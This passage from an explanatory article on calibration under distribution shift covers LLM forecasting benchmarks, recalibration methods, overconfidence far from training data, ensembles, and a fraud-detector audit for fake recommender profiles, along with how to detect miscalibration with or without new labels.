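A larger forecasting test had similar results for newer models. Li, Li and Cong (*Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, 2026) gave models only the question for 3,000 questions from Polymarket, another prediction market. On the more recent half, four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192, slightly better than the 0.216 of a constant forecast. Opus 4.6 scored 0.009 worse than the older Opus 4.1.

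Opus was better calibrated on the recent questions than on the older ones, with the calibration part of its Brier score falling from 0.023 to 0.012. The lower figure corresponds to a typical gap of about 11 percentage points between forecast and outcome. But its forecasts were worse at distinguishing events that happened from events that didn't on the recent questions. It had less information about them, and its probabilities seem to have reflected that.

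Not all of the recent questions were new to the models, however. Li and colleagues count a question as recent if it resolved on or after 30 June 2025, but they list later training cutoffs for three of the four Claude models. At least 480 of the 1,152 recent questions that Sonnet 4.6 answered resolved before its own cutoff. KalshiBench filters its questions more strictly.

*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) tested four models' forecasts of the tournament's 104 matches. The models made similar predictions and could not beat the betting market, but differed sharply in calibration.

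### When recalibration makes forecasts worse

Nel recommends recalibrating models before anyone relies on their forecasts. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) tested whether recalibration carries over from one set of questions to another. They fitted Platt scaling and isotonic regression to forecasts on questions from Polymarket and Metaculus, a forecasting site, then applied them to later questions from the same two sites and to 3,208 questions from Kalshi. The table shows the ECE of Qwen3-32B.

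| Adjustment | Polymarket and Metaculus | Kalshi |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.111 | 0.097 |
| Platt scaling | 0.079 | 0.148 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.040 | 0.141 |
| Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator | 0.046 | 0.059 |

Both standard methods improved calibration on the two sites they were fitted to and worsened it on Kalshi. A likely reason is that outcomes were much less balanced on the first two sites than on Kalshi, so an adjustment towards the more common outcome on those sites would move forecasts too far on Kalshi. The model's forecasts separated yes from no about equally well in both places, with an AUROC of 0.66 on the first two sites and 0.65 on Kalshi, but their accuracy was 80 per cent and 60 per cent respectively. That difference is hard to explain without a difference in balance.

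The last row shows the method Dai and colleagues propose. A small language model is trained on both the outcomes and the forecasts people made. It reads the question as well as the original forecast, so it can adjust the same forecast differently for different questions. The method carried over to Kalshi much better, although it too was less well calibrated there.

### Why calibration depends on the mix of inputs

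The accuracy at any confidence level is an average over all the inputs that receive that confidence. Write $S(x)$ for the model's confidence on input $x$ and $Q(x)$ for the true chance that its prediction is right. On a dataset $D$, the accuracy at confidence $c$ is

$$A_D(c) = E_D[\,Q(X) \mid S(X) = c\,]$$

Calibration requires this average to equal $c$. If the new data contain the same kinds of input in different proportions, the average changes, even though the model and the true chances stay the same.

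The earlier model's confidence was always 0.80, while its accuracy was 0.95 on well-known people and 0.65 on obscure ones. Its ECE was zero when half the questions were about each group. If nine in ten users ask about obscure people, its accuracy is 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.65 = 0.68, and the ECE rises to 0.12. If nine in ten ask about well-known people, its accuracy is 0.92 and it is underconfident by 0.12.

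A model stays calibrated under every change in the mix of inputs only if $S(x)$ equals $Q(x)$ for every $x$, which means its grouping loss is zero. Multicalibration gives weaker protection. A model calibrated separately on well-known people and on obscure people is also calibrated on any mixture of the two, but may still be miscalibrated on a group that nobody specified.

Neither property helps if $Q(x)$ itself changes. For example, the chance that the answer to "Will the central bank cut interest rates at its next meeting?" is yes changes from year to year, even though the question is the same. If the new data include a kind of input that was missing from the old data, calibration tests on the old data can't have measured the model's accuracy on that kind of input.

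### Confidence far from the training data

Hein and colleagues explained in 2019 why a network's confidence often rises as inputs become less like its training data. Their explanation applies to networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero.

Such a network is piecewise linear, meaning that it divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions and computes each logit by a linear formula within each region. An input multiplied by larger and larger numbers eventually enters a region that it never leaves, and from then on every logit changes at a constant rate. Unless the two fastest-growing logits grow at the same rate, the gap between them widens without limit and the softmax confidence approaches 1.

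For example, if the gap between two classes' logits grows by 0.5 per unit of distance, the confidence is 0.62 at a distance of 1, 0.993 at 10 and 0.99995 at 20. Temperature scaling only delays this rise. With a temperature of 2, the confidence reaches 0.993 at a distance of 20 instead of 10.

The argument applies to inputs that grow without limit. Pixel values are bounded, so it doesn't explain every confident error on a real photograph. Li and Hoiem offer a broader explanation in *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples*. Training adjusts a network's probabilities only where there are training data, so elsewhere they may be far from the true values.

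### Recalibration and ensembles on unfamiliar images

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues compared several ways of estimating uncertainty on artificially distorted data. Recalibration on the original data became less useful as the distortion grew. Ensembles, which average the probabilities of several separately trained networks, worsened less.

Li and Hoiem studied the same problem at about the same time with undistorted photographs. They trained a network to recognise gender from the faces of people aged 18 to 59, then tested it on younger and older people. A second network learned to tell cats from dogs and was tested on new breeds. A third learned to sort animals into mammals, birds, fishes and herptiles (reptiles and amphibians) and was tested on new species. They fitted each temperature using only familiar images. Each ensemble had ten networks.

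| Task | Images | Errors, single network | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling | ECE, ensemble with temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Familiar | 2.8% | 0.013 | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| Gender | Unfamiliar | 14.7% | 0.109 | 0.087 | 0.077 |
| Cat or dog | Familiar | 1.6% | 0.010 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Cat or dog | Unfamiliar | 9.5% | 0.078 | 0.060 | 0.042 |
| Animals | Familiar | 10.4% | 0.048 | 0.012 | 0.024 |
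| Animals | Unfamiliar | 29.1% | 0.187 | 0.118 | 0.080 |

Temperature scaling removed 60 to 75 per cent of the calibration error on familiar images, but only 20 to 37 per cent on unfamiliar ones. When the gender classifier was 99 per cent confident, it was 12 times as likely to be wrong about people outside the age range it had trained on as about people within it. In a fourth task, the familiar and unfamiliar photographs showed the same kinds of object and differed only in who had collected them and when. The expected calibration error was 0.005 on the familiar set and 0.010 on the unfamiliar one, so a new dataset does not always make calibration much worse.

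An ensemble helps when its members disagree. If six of ten networks give "dog" a probability of 0.99 and the other four give "cat" 0.99, the average for "dog" is about 0.60. Networks that start from different random weights tend to agree where they had plenty of training data and disagree elsewhere. But if all ten have learned the same shortcut, such as telling cats from dogs by colour, they make the same mistakes and the average stays near 0.99. The ensembles in the table were better calibrated than single networks on every unfamiliar set, but far worse calibrated than they were on familiar images. They also need ten times as much computation as a single network.

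Li and Hoiem tried to lower confidence most on the images that looked least familiar. They set the temperature for each image to

$$T(x) = T_0 + T_1 \times \text{novelty}(x)$$

where a separate detector supplied a novelty score between 0 and 1. When they fitted the two constants to familiar validation images, $T_1$ usually came out as zero, probably because those images contained too little novelty to reveal its value. When they fitted the constants for the gender task to a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar images, this method had a lower log loss than the calibrated ensemble (0.297 against 0.313). The formula could correct much of the overconfidence, but only with labels for some unfamiliar images. They suggest collecting a small validation set from a different source for this reason.

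### A fraud detector under ten conditions

*Auditing Representation-Space Fraud Detection* (Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur, 2026) tested detectors of fake user profiles in recommender systems. A seller might create such profiles to push a product up the recommendations. The audit covered ten combinations of dataset, attack and network. Here, AUROC measures how well the detector separates fake profiles from genuine ones, rather than correct predictions from wrong ones.

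| Dataset and attack | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, invented profiles | 1.000 | 0.006 |
| MovieLens, generated profiles with varied rating styles | 0.945 | 0.090 |
| CiaoDVD, invented profiles | 0.877 | 0.177 |
| CiaoDVD, copied profiles | 0.846 | 0.187 |
| Musical instruments, copied profiles | 0.805 | 0.263 |
| MovieLens, copied profiles | 0.494 | 0.374 |

Across all ten combinations, the ECE was at most 0.09 when the AUROC was 0.94 or higher, and between 0.18 and 0.37 when the AUROC was below 0.88. A low AUROC came with a high ECE here, but not in the calibrated models with constant confidence.

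The hardest attack copies a real user's list of items and adds one to three products the attacker wants to promote. The detector receives only a summary of each profile, computed by a network called LightGCN, which uses which items each user rated but ignores the ratings. Swarup and colleagues prove that if fake and genuine profiles have the same distribution after such a summary, every detector that relies on it has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. Better calibration or a larger ensemble cannot recover information that the summary discards. On MovieLens, the summaries of copied and genuine profiles have nearly the same distribution, but they differ more on the other two datasets.

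In the worst case, the detector's Brier score was 0.232 and its log loss 0.679, close to the 0.25 and 0.693 of a detector that gives every profile a probability of 0.5. These figures suggest that its predictions were uncertain, although the researchers describe it as confidently wrong. Only about 5 per cent of the profiles were fake, so an ECE of 0.374 means that the average predicted chance of fraud was at least about a third. The detector therefore greatly overstated the risk that genuine profiles were fake. An ordinary logistic fit would keep the average prediction close to 5 per cent, so part of the ECE may come from how the researchers turned scores into probabilities.

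For each attack, the researchers fitted and calibrated the detector on labelled profiles from that attack, then tested it on other profiles from the same attack. The audit therefore does not show how a detector performs on an attack that was absent from its training data. A company that had trained its detector only on invented profiles would have had no labelled copies to calibrate it on, and the detector might well have classified copies as genuine with high confidence.

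### How many new labels reveal the problem

Calibration measures can expose a large fault quickly once labelled data from the new conditions exist. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.95 on every input there but is right only 80 per cent of the time. Someone can label a random sample and raise an alarm if the number of errors would be unusual for a calibrated model.

| New labels | Errors expected at 0.95 | Alarm at | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of catching the fault |
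|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 4 errors | 1.6% | 59% |
| 100 | 5 | 10 errors | 2.8% | over 99% |

Labeling a hundred examples takes little work, whether they are photographs of cats and dogs or forecasts, but forecasts can't be labeled until the outcomes are known. If the new conditions affect only a small share of inputs, the sample has to come from that share, because a sample drawn from all inputs would dilute the model's errors on them.

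### Estimates without new labels

No method can measure calibration on new data without labels unless it makes further assumptions. When the five models answered the KalshiBench questions, the outcomes were not yet decided. Claude got 208 of 300 right, but with the same answers and confidences it might have got 150 if events had turned out differently. Any formula that used only the questions and Claude's answers would have given the same estimate in both cases. Methods that work without labels therefore assume that something stays the same between the old data and the new.

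Importance weighting assumes that the model's accuracy on each kind of input stays the same and only the mix changes. It weights each old labelled example by that kind of input's share of the new data divided by its share of the old data. In the example where questions about obscure people rise from half of the total to nine-tenths, those questions get a weight of 1.8 and the others 0.2. The weighted accuracy is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 1.8 × 0.65 = 0.68, which is the correct figure and requires no new labels. The method cannot account for a kind of input that has no examples in the old data.

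Another approach assumes that the classes become more or less common but each class looks the same as before. Suppose a fraud detector flags 90 per cent of fake profiles and 5 per cent of genuine ones in testing. If it flags 13.5 per cent of new profiles, this implies that a tenth of the new profiles are fake, because 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.135. But if attackers switch to copied profiles and the detector flags those no more often than genuine ones, it flags 5 per cent of all profiles however many are fake, and the method gives an estimate of zero fakes.

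Some methods use a model's confidence to estimate its accuracy on new data. One finds the confidence threshold at which the share of old predictions above it equals the model's accuracy on the old data, then uses the share of new predictions above that threshold as the estimate. This works if confidence falls when accuracy does, but in a blind spot confidence doesn't fall, as with the vision-language model on very dark photographs. The rate at which two separately trained networks disagree can also serve as an estimate of the error rate, but it misses every case where both give the same wrong answer.

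Unlabelled data can still show that inputs are unusual, which helps a developer decide what to label first. For copied profiles, Swarup and colleagues found a simple check that measures how much each profile's raw list of items overlaps with that of the most similar other profile, without using LightGCN's summary. The check needs no labels or training, and it had an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.97 on all four combinations with copied profiles, including those where the detector did no better than chance. However, it can't distinguish a copy from its original, so it also flags many of the real users whose profiles the attackers copied.
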